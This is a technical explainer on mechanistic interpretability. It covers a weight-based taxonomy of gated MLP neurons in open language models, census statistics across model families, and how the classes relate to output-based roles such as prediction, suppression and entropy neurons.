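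Folding can change a neuron's class. Take γ = (2, 0.5), w_in = (1, −1) and w_out = (1, 1). The raw cosine is 0. The folded input vector is (2, −0.5), its dot product with w_out is 1.5, and the cosine is

1.5 / (√4.25 · √2) ≈ 0.51.

If the gate vector lies along a third coordinate, the neuron moves from orthogonal output to conditional enrichment.

The example works because the larger gain falls on the coordinate where w_in and w_out agree. In a model with thousands of coordinates, gains unrelated to the weights would instead shrink most cosines slightly. If half of the gains are 2 and half are 0.5, a typical cosine shrinks to about 0.86 of its raw value, which is the mean gain divided by the root mean square gain (1.25/1.46). A raw cosine of 0.55 would drop to about 0.47, below the cutoff. Folding doesn't change the cosines when all gains are equal.

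It is less clear which published cosines include the gain. For the 2025 taxonomy, Gerstner and Schütze used TransformerLens, an interpretability library that can fold the gain when it loads a model. In *GLUScope*, they point to the weight preprocessing in their later manuscript *Weakening neurons* but don't list the steps. This uncertainty doesn't affect the table of six neurons, because OLMo-7B has no learned gain. For Llama, Mistral and other models with learned gains, anyone repeating the measurement should compute the cosines with and without the gain and count how many neurons change class.

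### How a neuron affects its own activation

The classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. To see what happens at other gate values, we can work out how the neuron's output would change its own activation. The derivation below uses only the neuron's formula and isn't taken from the taxonomy paper.

Let g = w_gate · x, so that the activation is f = Swish(g) (w_in · x). Now add a small multiple ε of w_out to x. The gate pre-activation changes by ε (w_gate · w_out) and the input pre-activation by ε (w_in · w_out). By the product rule, the activation changes by about εF, where

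F = Swish′(g) (w_in · x) (w_gate · w_out) + Swish(g) (w_in · w_out).

The first term is the effect through the gate, and the second is the effect through the input vector. Swish′, the slope of Swish, is 0.93 at g = 1 and 0.07 at g = −1.

The neuron adds f · w_out to the stream. If the same neuron read the stream again after this addition, its activation would be about f + fF, provided the addition is small and we ignore any change in the normalization. Whatever the sign of f, the neuron strengthens its own activation if F is positive and weakens it if F is negative.

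F simplifies for neurons that fit their class exactly. Orthogonal output neurons have F = 0. In the conditional classes the first term vanishes, leaving Swish(g) times w_in · w_out. For proportional change neurons the second term vanishes, and F has the sign of the input pre-activation when the gate is open. The same proportional change neuron can strengthen itself on one token and weaken itself on the next, so its class has no separate enriching and depleting versions.

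Real neurons have both terms. The next table uses the cosines of the conditional enrichment neuron 28.9766, with all vectors scaled to length 1 and the input pre-activation set to 1.

| g | Swish(g) | First term | Second term | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.03 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

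The second term is positive when the gate is open and negative when g is below zero, even though w_in · w_out is the same in every row. A neuron classified as conditional enrichment weakly depletes when g is negative. The signs are reversed for a conditional depletion neuron.

Oh and colleagues build their measure on the same idea. They take the gradient of a neuron's activation as its effective reading direction, include the effect of normalization, and average the result over many inputs. If the average direction points against the output vector, they call the neuron opposed, and otherwise amplifying. In the ungated models they trained, the average slope of the activation function is positive for nearly every neuron, so the sign of the input-output cosine usually classifies the neuron correctly. In a gated neuron, the gate value multiplies w_in, and the average gate value can be negative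 if the gate is closed most of the time.

The average can then contradict the class. For example, an exact conditional enrichment neuron with unit-length vectors might have a gate pre-activation of 2 on 10% of tokens and −1 on the other 90%. The average of F is 0.1 · 1.76 − 0.9 · 0.27, or about −0.07, so the neuron counts as opposed. It would count as amplifying only if the gate were open on more than about 13% of tokens. But if the input pre-activation has the same size on every token, the tokens with an open gate account for about 83% of the neuron's total squared output, and the neuron enriches on those tokens.

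## What the weights of twelve models show

In May 2025, Gerstner and Schütze reported the three cosines for every MLP neuron in twelve open models. These were four Llama models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B), two models each from the OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. The two Gemma models use GeGLU, and the other ten use SwiGLU. The calculation takes less than a minute per model, so they did not need to sample neurons or choose layers in advance.

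The twelve models come from six families, and models in the same family share much of their design, so they are not twelve independent cases. The largest has nine billion parameters, and the pattern could change in much larger models.

### How common each class is

Gerstner and Schütze use Llama-3.2-3B as their main example because they consider it representative. About 25% of its neurons are input manipulators, and the other 75% have orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28 layers, input manipulators make up as much as 50% of neurons. Even if the share were 50% in all five of those layers, they would contain only just over a third of the model's input manipulators, and the other 23 layers would average about 20%.

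More than 80% of these input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, which make up over a fifth of the model's neurons. The other four classes of input manipulator together make up less than 5% of the model's neurons.

For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze published the exact counts, from which the shares below follow:

| Class | Typical | Atypical | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | – | 54.6% |
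| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 243 | 604 | 0.24% |
| Enrichment | 24 | 236 | 0.07% |

Input manipulators make up 45% of the neurons in OLMo-7B, almost twice the share in Llama-3.2-3B. Conditional enrichment neurons are again the largest group, at 77% of input manipulators, and outnumber conditional depletion neurons by almost ten to one. In the two unconditional classes, though, depletion neurons outnumber enrichment neurons by about three to one.

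According to the paper's abstract, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers. This refers to conditional enrichment neurons, because unconditional enrichment is the rarest class in OLMo-7B, with 24 typical cases.

The unconditional classes are rare because few neurons have similar gate and input vectors. Among OLMo-7B's 159,879 input manipulators, only 1,113 (0.7%) have a gate-input cosine above 0.5 in absolute value. A neuron with perpendicular gate and input vectors can still be an atypical enrichment or depletion neuron, but at least half of its output vector's squared length must lie in the plane of those two vectors, compared with at least a quarter for a conditional neuron.

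Most gate-input cosines are near zero in the other models too. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that two perpendicular reading vectors are useful because they let a neuron respond to a narrower set of inputs than a single direction would. That may be true, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, so the cosines would be near zero even if training did nothing to align the reading vectors. Unlike these near-zero cosines, the alignment between input and output vectors needs an explanation.

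### How the cosines change with depth

In all twelve models, the median input-output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B it peaks in the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment neurons are common, and later drops below zero. From that point on, more than half of the neurons in a layer have an output vector that points at least slightly against their input vector.

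A slightly negative cosine is not enough to classify a neuron as a depletion neuron. Late layers of Llama-3.2-3B contain relatively few input manipulators, and many of those are proportional change neurons. OLMo-7B has 847 depletion neurons. Even if all of them were in its last layer, they would make up less than 8% of that layer's 11,008 neurons. The shift towards depletion is therefore mostly a weak tendency across many neurons, plus a small group of neurons with strongly negative cosines.

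The median absolute value of the gate-output cosine stays fairly close to zero in every layer, but the values spread out widely in the early-middle layers and again in the last few. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the spread to proportional change neurons, which appear at both depths, and to the depletion neurons near the end.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the same input-output cosine independently. They were studying why adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output, and they covered both gated and ungated models. Their figures are medians for layers between one eighth and five eighths of the way through the network, which means layers 4 to 19 in a 32-layer model:

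| Model | Activation | Gated | Median input-output cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Swish | yes | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Swish | yes | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Swish | yes | 0.365 |
| Llama-2-7B | Swish | yes | 0.321 |
| Gemma-2B | GELU | yes | 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Swish | yes | 0.309 |
| OLMo-1B | Swish | yes | 0.038 |
| OPT-1.3B | ReLU | no | 0.026 |
| GPT-2 | GELU | no | −0.096 |
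| GPT-2 medium | GELU | no | −0.102 |
| Pythia-160m | GELU | no | −0.362 |

Three more gated models, TinyLlama-1.1B, OLMoE-1B-7B and Phi-3-mini, have medians between 0.16 and 0.36. (Gemma-2B predates the two Gemma 2 models in the census.) The near-equal values for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are less surprising because Meta derived the smaller model from larger Llama 3.1 models by pruning and distillation.

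Dam and Gopalakrishnan left the normalization gain out of the cosines in the table. When they included it and looked only at the sign of the alignment, 53% to 91% of the neurons in these layers still had positive alignment, depending on the model. The positive tendency in gated models therefore doesn't depend on whether the gain is included, although the class of a single neuron may.

A direction shared by all neurons probably doesn't explain medians this large. It would need a cosine of about 0.6 with both a neuron's input vector and its output vector to produce a cosine of 0.37 between them on its own.

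The medians also show how much the class shares depend on the cutoff. In Mistral-7B, roughly half of the neurons in these layers have an input-output cosine above 0.4, so with a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, about half would count as conditional or unconditional enrichment. Two models can have considerably different class shares just because most neurons lie slightly above the cutoff in one and slightly below it in the other.

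### Do neurons form six groups?

To see whether the classes match natural groups, Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron in a layer as a point, with the gate-output cosine on the horizontal axis and the input-output cosine on the vertical axis. If the six classes were natural groups, each would form its own cluster, with orthogonal output neurons around the origin.

In the plots, most layers have one large cluster above the horizontal axis, near the area for conditional enrichment, and this cluster moves below the axis in the last few layers. There is no cluster at the origin, even though orthogonal output is the largest class in both Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-7B. Many neurons in that class belong to clusters centered above or below the origin. With random weights, almost every point would lie within about 0.06 of the origin.

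The 0.5 cutoff often splits a cluster, so neurons on either side of it may do much the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that even orthogonal output neurons manipulate their input to some extent. For these neurons, the label mostly means that the alignment is too weak to pass the cutoff, not that reading and writing are unrelated.

The middle layers of many models also have "arms", thin trails of outliers that run from the main cluster towards the areas for proportional change and depletion. Along an arm, one class passes gradually into another.

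The main cluster also stays well inside the unit disk that bounds neurons with perpendicular reading vectors. A perfect conditional enrichment neuron would be at the top of that disk, but hardly any neurons are there. Similarly, the cosines in GPT-2 and Pythia rarely exceed 0.8 in absolute value.

If a neuron in this cluster has perpendicular reading vectors, an input-output cosine of 0.6 and a gate-output cosine of 0, then 64% of its output vector's squared length lies outside the reading plane. Gerstner and Schütze interpret such neurons as adding new but related information. For example, a neuron might read a direction for Ireland and write one closer to Dublin. The cosine is compatible with this interpretation, but it doesn't determine whether the other 64% represents a related concept, an unrelated one, or several.

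### Where the model families differ

All twelve models have many conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers and lean towards depletion in the last ones. Mistral-7B has the highest early-middle median that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured. The clearest exceptions are in the first layer and the second half of the network.

The first layer varies most from model to model. Conditional enrichment neurons are already common there in Yi and the two OLMo models. Yi-6B is the extreme case, with 68% of the neurons in layer 0. The next layers have almost none, but the neurons become common again in layers 11 to 17 of 32, where they make up around 25% of each layer.

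Some models, especially the OLMo ones, also have a sizable group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers, shortly after the conditional enrichment wave. In OLMo-1B the group peaks in layer 9 of 16, with 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%). In the scatter plots for OLMo these neurons form a separate cluster below the horizontal axis, so here the taxonomy does identify a distinct group.

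This group may also explain why OLMo-1B's median of 0.038 is so far below those of the other gated models. That median covers layers 2 to 9, which include the peak of conditional depletion. A median near zero can come from many weakly aligned neurons or from two large groups with opposite signs, and the plots for OLMo suggest the second. The comparison is a little uncertain because Dam and Gopalakrishnan used the July 2024 release of OLMo-1B, and Gerstner and Schütze don't say which release they used.

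In the last few layers (25 to 27 in Llama-3.2-3B), a new cluster appears in the two bottom corners of the plot, near the depletion area. Both corners hold the same kind of neuron, because the sign of the gate-output cosine carries no information on its own. In some models, the last layer has another cluster near the top of the vertical axis. Its neurons have almost perpendicular reading vectors and lie close to conditional enrichment. A final layer can therefore contain both neurons that strengthen what they read and neurons that weaken it, which the median alone would not reveal.

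### The reversed order in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the strongly opposed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues singled out and the erase neurons that Kearney tested are near the start of the network. In gated models, conditional enrichment is common in the early-middle layers, and writing against the input becomes more common in later layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure, and question how far earlier findings on ungated models apply to gated ones.

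The medians in the table above, which use the same measure for every model, support the contrast for the early-middle layers. They are positive for all ten gated models and negative for GPT-2, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160m. But OPT-1.3B, which also has no gate, has a slightly positive median, almost equal to OLMo-1B's. This doesn't contradict Voita and colleagues' finding that most token detectors in OPT suppress the tokens that trigger them, because those detectors are a small minority of the neurons.

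There is less evidence about the late layers. A complete reversal would require GPT-2's late neurons to lean towards enrichment, which doesn't follow from its opposed neurons being in early layers.

It is also uncertain whether the gate causes the difference. The ungated models are older, were trained on different text and differ in their normalization and biases. The median also depends on the amount of training. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed the saved training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a gated model, and found a median of about −0.30 somewhere between 33 and 64 billion tokens, which is more negative than GPT-2's. By 3 trillion tokens it had risen to 0.04. TinyLlama, also gated, already had a median of 0.17 at its first available checkpoint, after 105 billion tokens, so gated models don't all start out opposed. Isolating the gate's effect would require comparing models that differ only in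 the gate.

### Factual recall and sharper predictions

Gerstner and Schütze offer a hypothesis for why models enrich early and deplete late. It builds on *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), in which Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark divide a model's computation into stages of inference. In the stage they call feature engineering, the model builds up useful features of the input. In residual sharpening, near the end, it removes attributes not needed to predict the next token.

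Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons do much of the feature engineering, particularly an early step of factual recall. As Geva and colleagues (2023) described this step, the model first adds related concepts to its representation of a subject, and later components draw on them. At the word "Ireland", for example, it might add information about Dublin before the capital is needed. Depletion neurons would contribute to residual sharpening by removing directions that are no longer relevant.

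The hypothesis fits the layer profile. It also fits the moderate cosines, because a neuron that adds a related concept should write something similar but not identical to what it reads. However, a neuron that mainly amplifies an existing feature can have the same cosines. The late-layer enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined seem mainly to amplify, since they write the same concept they read. Membership in the class is therefore not enough to identify a neuron that takes part in recall.

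Yi-6B is hard to reconcile with a link between conditional enrichment neurons and factual recall. In layer 0, the residual stream contains little more than the token's embedding and the output of one attention layer. If 68% of the neurons there are conditional enrichment neurons, they probably have another use at that depth, such as refining the representation of single tokens. The location of factual knowledge is also disputed. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* cites model-editing research that places it in the middle MLP layers, and follow-up studies that suggest it can be spread across layers. A peak in conditional enrichment neurons in one range of layers is weaker evidence for a link with recall if facts aren't concentrated there.

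A model can suppress tokens in its late layers whether or not it has many depletion neurons there, as in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons promoting particular tokens become more common after the halfway point, until suppression neurons increase sharply at the very end. This held in all five GPT-2 medium models they studied and largely held in five Pythia models. They proposed that the model first makes positive predictions and then sharpens or recalibrates them. Suppression here refers to a neuron's effect on token scores, so these neurons, like the token detectors in OPT, need not be depletion neurons by their weights.

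The term "enrichment" is also accurate only when the gate is open. A closed gate makes a conditional enrichment neuron subtract a little of what it reads, and in the early-middle layers of the gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token.

The census can't show whether the hypothesis is right, because it uses no text and measures no predictions. Gerstner and Schütze present the link to the stages as a conjecture and planned to test it with ablations, switching off selected neurons and observing what the model can no longer do. If the hypothesis is correct, removing conditional enrichment neurons from the early-middle layers should harm factual recall more than removing the same number of other neurons from those layers. Removing the late depletion neurons should leave irrelevant attributes in the stream and make the predictions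 less sharp.

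## Do the classes match roles defined by output?

Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by what they write. Each role depends on the neuron's output vector and some other part of the model, usually the unembedding, but not on what the neuron reads. The taxonomy instead compares a neuron's own three vectors and uses no other part of the model. If the two schemes agreed, a neuron's class alone would be a guide to its effect on predictions. Gerstner and Schütze compared the schemes for every neuron in OLMo-7B.

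### Five output-based roles

Three of the roles come from the cosines between w_out and the unembedding column of every token in the vocabulary.

A prediction neuron promotes a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium that promotes the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Most of its token cosines lie close together and a few lie far out, which gives a high kurtosis (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations). The skew, which uses the third power and so keeps the sign, is positive because the outliers are above the mean.

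A suppression neuron's token cosines have high kurtosis and negative skew. One example lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron shifts the scores of most of the vocabulary, some up and some down, so its token cosines have high variance. One example promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the rest.

Entropy neurons change how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, with little effect on which token is most likely. Their output vectors lie mostly in the near-null space of the unembedding, the directions that it maps to nearly zero.

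Attention-deactivation neurons act on attention heads. A head's attention weights sum to one, and heads often put nearly all of that weight on the first token of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the median head's output for the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens, so attending there nearly switches the head off. The score for a neuron and a head is

w_out · (W_Q k_first),

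where k_first is the first token's key vector, W_Q is the head's query matrix, and w_out has length 1. To test the score, Gurnee and colleagues deleted a layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of one head in layer 5. Where the neuron had been positively active, the head then paid less attention to the first token and its output grew.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that several of them, together with prediction neurons for the same tokens, produce a better calibrated estimate. A neuron that detects evidence for a token and then lowers that token's probability seems very similar to a depletion neuron.

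### Fitting the roles to gated neurons

The definitions need cutoffs, and Gerstner and Schütze chose theirs partly for convenience. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which put the variance cutoff at 0.0007, about three times the variance expected for random directions. They then set the kurtosis cutoff high enough that no neuron could be both a partition neuron and a prediction or suppression neuron. This required an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) of about 231. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, a neuron would reach this cutoff if it had a cosine of about 0.58 with ten tokens and its other cosines were spread as they would be for random directions. Many neurons with a milder preference for certain tokens therefore get no role.

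For entropy neurons, they used a test from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). For each neuron in the last layer, they measured how much of w_out lies along the 40 directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and two neurons had an unusually large share. For attention deactivation, they scaled both vectors in the score to length 1 and required a score above 0.71 or below −0.71, which means the neuron's vector lies within 45 degrees of the head's direction or its opposite.

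The weak step is telling prediction from suppression. For a GPT-2 neuron the skew settles the question, but a SwiGLU neuron can write strongly with either sign, so it can promote its tokens on one input and suppress them on another. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of the activation from cos(w_gate, w_in). A neuron counts as a prediction neuron if

cos(w_gate, w_in) · skew

is positive, and as a suppression neuron if it is negative. This product at least survives the sign symmetry, because reversing w_in and w_out reverses both factors. They treat the sign of the attention score the same way, and they describe the guess as "not very trustworthy".

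How good the guess can be depends on the size of the cosine. If the normalized stream pointed in all directions equally often, an open gate would come with a positive input pre-activation with probability

1/2 + arcsin(cos(w_gate, w_in)) / π.

This is a standard result for normally distributed inputs. At a cosine of 0.5 the probability is two thirds. For neuron 29.4180, the orthogonal output example from earlier, the cosine is −0.0272 and the probability is 49%. The rule labels it a suppression neuron for "there", but its recorded activations run from −2.31 to 14.41, and the large positive ones promote "there". The rule also fails for the depletion neuron 31.9634, which it labels a prediction neuron for "again" although the strongest recorded activation suppresses that word. For the other four case-study neurons, the rule's label matches the effect of the strongest activation.

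### The cross-table for OLMo-7B

Only 2,735 of the 352,256 neurons (0.78%) get any output-based role. The counts below come from Gerstner and Schütze, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Class | All neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Share with any role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion, typical | 243 | 73 | 0 | 51 | 52% |
| Depletion, atypical | 604 | 114 | 0 | 61 | 29% |
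| Conditional depletion, typical | 12,439 | 68 | 1 | 24 | 0.8% |
| Conditional depletion, atypical | 44 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 73% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0.8% |
| Proportional change, typical | 23,814 | 111 | 206 | 139 | 1.9% |
| Proportional change, atypical | 128 | 25 | 0 | 16 | 34% |
| Conditional enrichment, typical | 121,673 | 48 | 0 | 179 | 0.2% |
| Conditional enrichment, atypical | 674 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2.1% |
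| Enrichment, typical | 24 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Enrichment, atypical | 236 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 6.8% |
| All | 352,256 | 1,319 | 410 | 1,000 | 0.78% |

The remaining six neurons with a role are the two entropy neurons and four attention-deactivation neurons. Both entropy neurons are classed as typical conditional depletion. Of the four attention-deactivation neurons, two are classed as typical depletion and two as atypical proportional change.

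Among typical depletion neurons, 30% are prediction neurons, about 80 times the rate in the whole model. Gerstner and Schütze say that most depletion neurons have the prediction or partition role. That is true of the typical ones, but including the more numerous atypical ones lowers the share to 35%.

Depletion may not be the main factor, though. In all five input manipulator classes, neurons with aligned gate and input vectors are more likely to have a role than neurons where the two are closer to perpendicular. The gap is largest for conditional depletion, at 73% against 0.8%. This difference doesn't follow from the role definitions, which use only the sign of the gate-input cosine. That cosine identifies neurons with a role better than their class does, even though it isn't one of the two cosines that define the six classes.

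Depth complicates all of these comparisons. In OLMo-7B, prediction neurons and depletion neurons are both mostly in the last layers. If all 1,319 prediction neurons were in the last four of the 32 layers, they would make up 3% of the neurons there, and a depletion neuron in those layers would be ten times as likely as the others to be a prediction neuron, rather than 80 times. Depth could also explain why conditional enrichment neurons, which are concentrated in earlier layers, so rarely have a role. A table for each layer would separate the effect of depth from the effect of class.

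### Depletion without suppression

None of the 847 depletion neurons is a suppression neuron, despite the similar names. Of the suppression neurons, 206 are proportional change neurons, 203 are orthogonal output neurons, and one is a conditional depletion neuron.

A typical depletion neuron that also has the prediction label detects a direction that lowers the scores of some set of tokens, then pushes those scores back up. In the taxonomy's terms, it depletes "minus again" rather than "again". We can choose the neuron's signs so that its gate and input vectors have a positive cosine with each other, and both then point against w_out. The sign rule expects a positive activation, so the prediction label means that w_out promotes those tokens.

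OLMo-7B has no depletion neurons with the suppression label, which would detect a token and write against it, that pass the kurtosis cutoff. This result is only as reliable as the sign rule. The rule should work best for neurons with strongly aligned reading vectors, but the strongest activation of one such neuron, 31.9634, has the unexpected sign.

The sign rule also affects the orthogonal output row. If the sign of the gate-input cosine were unrelated to the skew, about half of those 1,029 neurons would count as prediction neurons, but 80% do. So the two are related in the weights even where the cosine is small. Recorded activations are needed to determine whether these neurons promote their tokens more often than they suppress them.

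### Which label predicts the other

The association is statistically as strong in the other direction. Prediction neurons are also 80 times as likely as neurons overall to be in the typical depletion class, but this only raises the probability from 0.07% to 5.5%. How useful one label is for predicting the other therefore depends on how common the other is.

Knowing that a neuron is in the typical depletion class helps predict whether it has a role, because about half of the neurons in that class have one. An orthogonal output neuron has a 0.80% chance of having a role, practically the same as any neuron. The four rows of the table where fewer than 2% of neurons have a role contain 99.4% of all neurons and 85% of those with a role, so for most neurons that have a role, knowing the class helps little in predicting it.

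Predicting a neuron's class from its role works worse than the reverse. Of the prediction neurons, 63% are orthogonal output neurons, compared with 55% of all neurons, so orthogonal output would be the best guess even without knowing the role. Partition neurons are similar, with 52% in that class. The suppression role is more informative, since it narrows the options to two classes and makes proportional change about seven times as likely as in the whole model.

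Attention deactivation may be an exception. Many neurons with a high score for this role already count as partition neurons. If they are included, 21 neurons pass the cutoff and 14 of them are typical depletion neurons, so the role does predict the class, although for a very small group.

### Roles that need the rest of the model

The cosines can't define any of these roles because they don't determine where the output vector points. Rotating a neuron's three vectors together, with the rest of the model unchanged, preserves the angles between them, so the class stays the same. But the rotation can point the output vector in any direction, for example at a single token or into the near-null space of the unembedding. Any match between class and role is therefore learned, and could be different in another model.

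Entropy neurons are the clearest case, because their effect also depends on the final normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A neuron that writes into the unembedding's near-null space hardly changes any score directly, but it makes the stream longer or shorter, and the division then shrinks or enlarges all scores together. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and 1.73 times as long, the stream's length doubles. This halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0 and changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

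Gurnee and colleagues first saw this in a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had one of the largest weight norms in the model but the smallest variance of all neurons in its effect on the token scores. When they set its activation to larger values, the normalization scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and had the opposite effect.

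Stolfo and colleagues then measured how much of the effect passes through the normalization. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, then did the same while holding the normalization scale at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made the change in loss much smaller for the entropy neurons, but hardly affected it for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The normalization accounted for up to about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

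LLaMA-2 7B is the most relevant model here because it uses SwiGLU and is one of the twelve in the census. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its strongest entropy neuron, 31.3228, at its average activation, the entropy of the predictions fell. The loss fell where the model's prediction had been correct and rose where it had been wrong. The neuron therefore seems to act as a hedge, raising the loss slightly on correct predictions and reducing it on confident mistakes. A similar neuron in GPT-2 Small is active when a passage repeats and the model predicts the next token with very high confidence. Capping it during the repetition lowered the entropy by up to 70% on artificial sequences and up to 20% on natural text.

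These results suggest how the two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B might work. When its gate is open, a conditional depletion neuron pulls the component it reads towards zero. If that component lies largely in the near-null space, the neuron reduces the norm of the residual stream and makes the model more confident, which is the opposite of what neuron 31.3228 does. This is an inference from the weights, since Gerstner and Schütze did not ablate either neuron. Two neurons are also too few to establish a link between the class and the role.

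Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in text. This shift is along a direction with one entry per token, equal to the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average log frequency across tokens. To find the neurons, they again replaced activations with their averages, but this time restored the scores along that direction. They then looked for neurons whose effect shrank with the scores restored. They report such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, none of which has gated layers.

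One of them, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, shows that even the output vector isn't always enough to predict a neuron's effect. Raising its activation brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies, although its weights alone would suggest the opposite, because it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model on average overpredicts common tokens, so lowering their scores brings the prediction closer to their true frequencies.

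### Entropy neurons and conflicting facts

Since entropy neurons respond to repetition, they might also influence whether a model copies a claim from its prompt or relies on what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from its stored knowledge ("France") or with something else. In five models, including the SwiGLU models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons from the same layer.

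In Llama-3-8B, about ten of the 14,336 neurons in the last layer qualified. Ablating them changed the type of answer in 0.5% of cases, more than nearly all random sets did. When the model had originally given neither the context's answer nor its stored one, 6.2% of cases switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets. When it had given its stored answer, only 0.5% switched, no more than for random sets. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, 2.2% of the stored answers switched to the context's answer and none of the "neither" answers did. The overall effect was also less unusual in Mistral-7B, at the 91st percentile of the random sets.

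Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The evidence supports a small effect that differs between models and depends heavily on the replacement value. Using the median instead of the average changed the type of only 0.1% of Llama-3-8B's answers, while using values near the top of each neuron's usual range changed 99.5%. The larger figure probably reflects how badly these neurons can disrupt the model more than what they normally do.

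Entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively short output vectors, unlike those in GPT-2, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped length as a criterion. They selected neurons only by the variance of the output vector's cosines with the token unembeddings and by the share of the vector that lies in the unembedding's near-null space. Both measures require the unembedding matrix.

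## Reading single neurons through their tokens

Two neurons with the same three cosines can relate to entirely different subjects. To identify these subjects in OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze took one neuron per class and listed the top and bottom tokens for its vectors. They also collected the passages that activated it most strongly in a sample of Dolma, the model's training text.

### Five neurons from the last layers

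They considered only prediction and suppression neurons, which make up 0.5% of the model. From each class they took the neuron whose output vector had the highest kurtosis over tokens, except in the orthogonal output class, where they took the clearest suppression neuron. All six neurons are in the last four of the 32 layers.

The output vectors are clear because of how the neurons were selected, so their clarity is not a finding. When a reading vector is closely aligned with such an output vector, the same words tend to appear in both lists. The less aligned vectors and the passages are more informative. The table omits the depletion neuron, 31.9634, because it is hard to interpret without its recorded activations.

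| Neuron | Gate vector | Input vector | Output vector | Strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 (enrichment) | similar to output | similar to output | towards "review" | 13.75 and −2.25 |
| 28.9766 (conditional enrichment) | towards "well", away from "far" and "high" | similar to output | towards "well" | 18.63 and −3.66 |
| 29.10900 (conditional depletion) | towards "today" and "nowadays", away from "these" | opposite to output | towards "these" | 12.79 and −2.18 |
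| 30.10972 (proportional change) | similar to output | towards "when", away from "timing" and "dates" | away from "when" | 2.67 and −6.14 |
| 29.4180 (orthogonal output) | towards "here" and "therein", away from "there" and "we" | towards "here" and "in" | towards "there" | 14.41 and −2.31 |

Neuron 28.4737 is the simplest example. All three of its vectors point towards "review", so it strengthens that prediction when the residual stream already contains it. Its strongest activation is on the line break after the description of an e-book, just before the heading "Reviews". Neuron 28.9766 does the same for "well", and its strongest activation is on "Oh" in a passage that continues with ", well". In both cases, the tokens show which word the neuron promotes, and the neuron behaves as its class would lead one to expect.

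Neuron 29.10900 promotes "these" when it is absent. Its input vector points away from "these", and its cosines show that it writes against that vector, so its output points towards "these". From the cosines alone, the neuron could be mistaken for one that removes a prediction. The gate vector points towards "today" and "nowadays", which fits Gerstner and Schütze's view that the neuron helps to predict the phrase "these days". Its strongest activation comes after a sentence about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat", where "these days" would fit, although the actual text has a full stop.

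Neuron 30.10972's strongest activations are negative. Its gate opens if "when" is not already a likely next token. Words about time make the input pre-activation negative, and since the output vector points away from "when", the negative activation promotes "when". If the gate is open but there are no words about time, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

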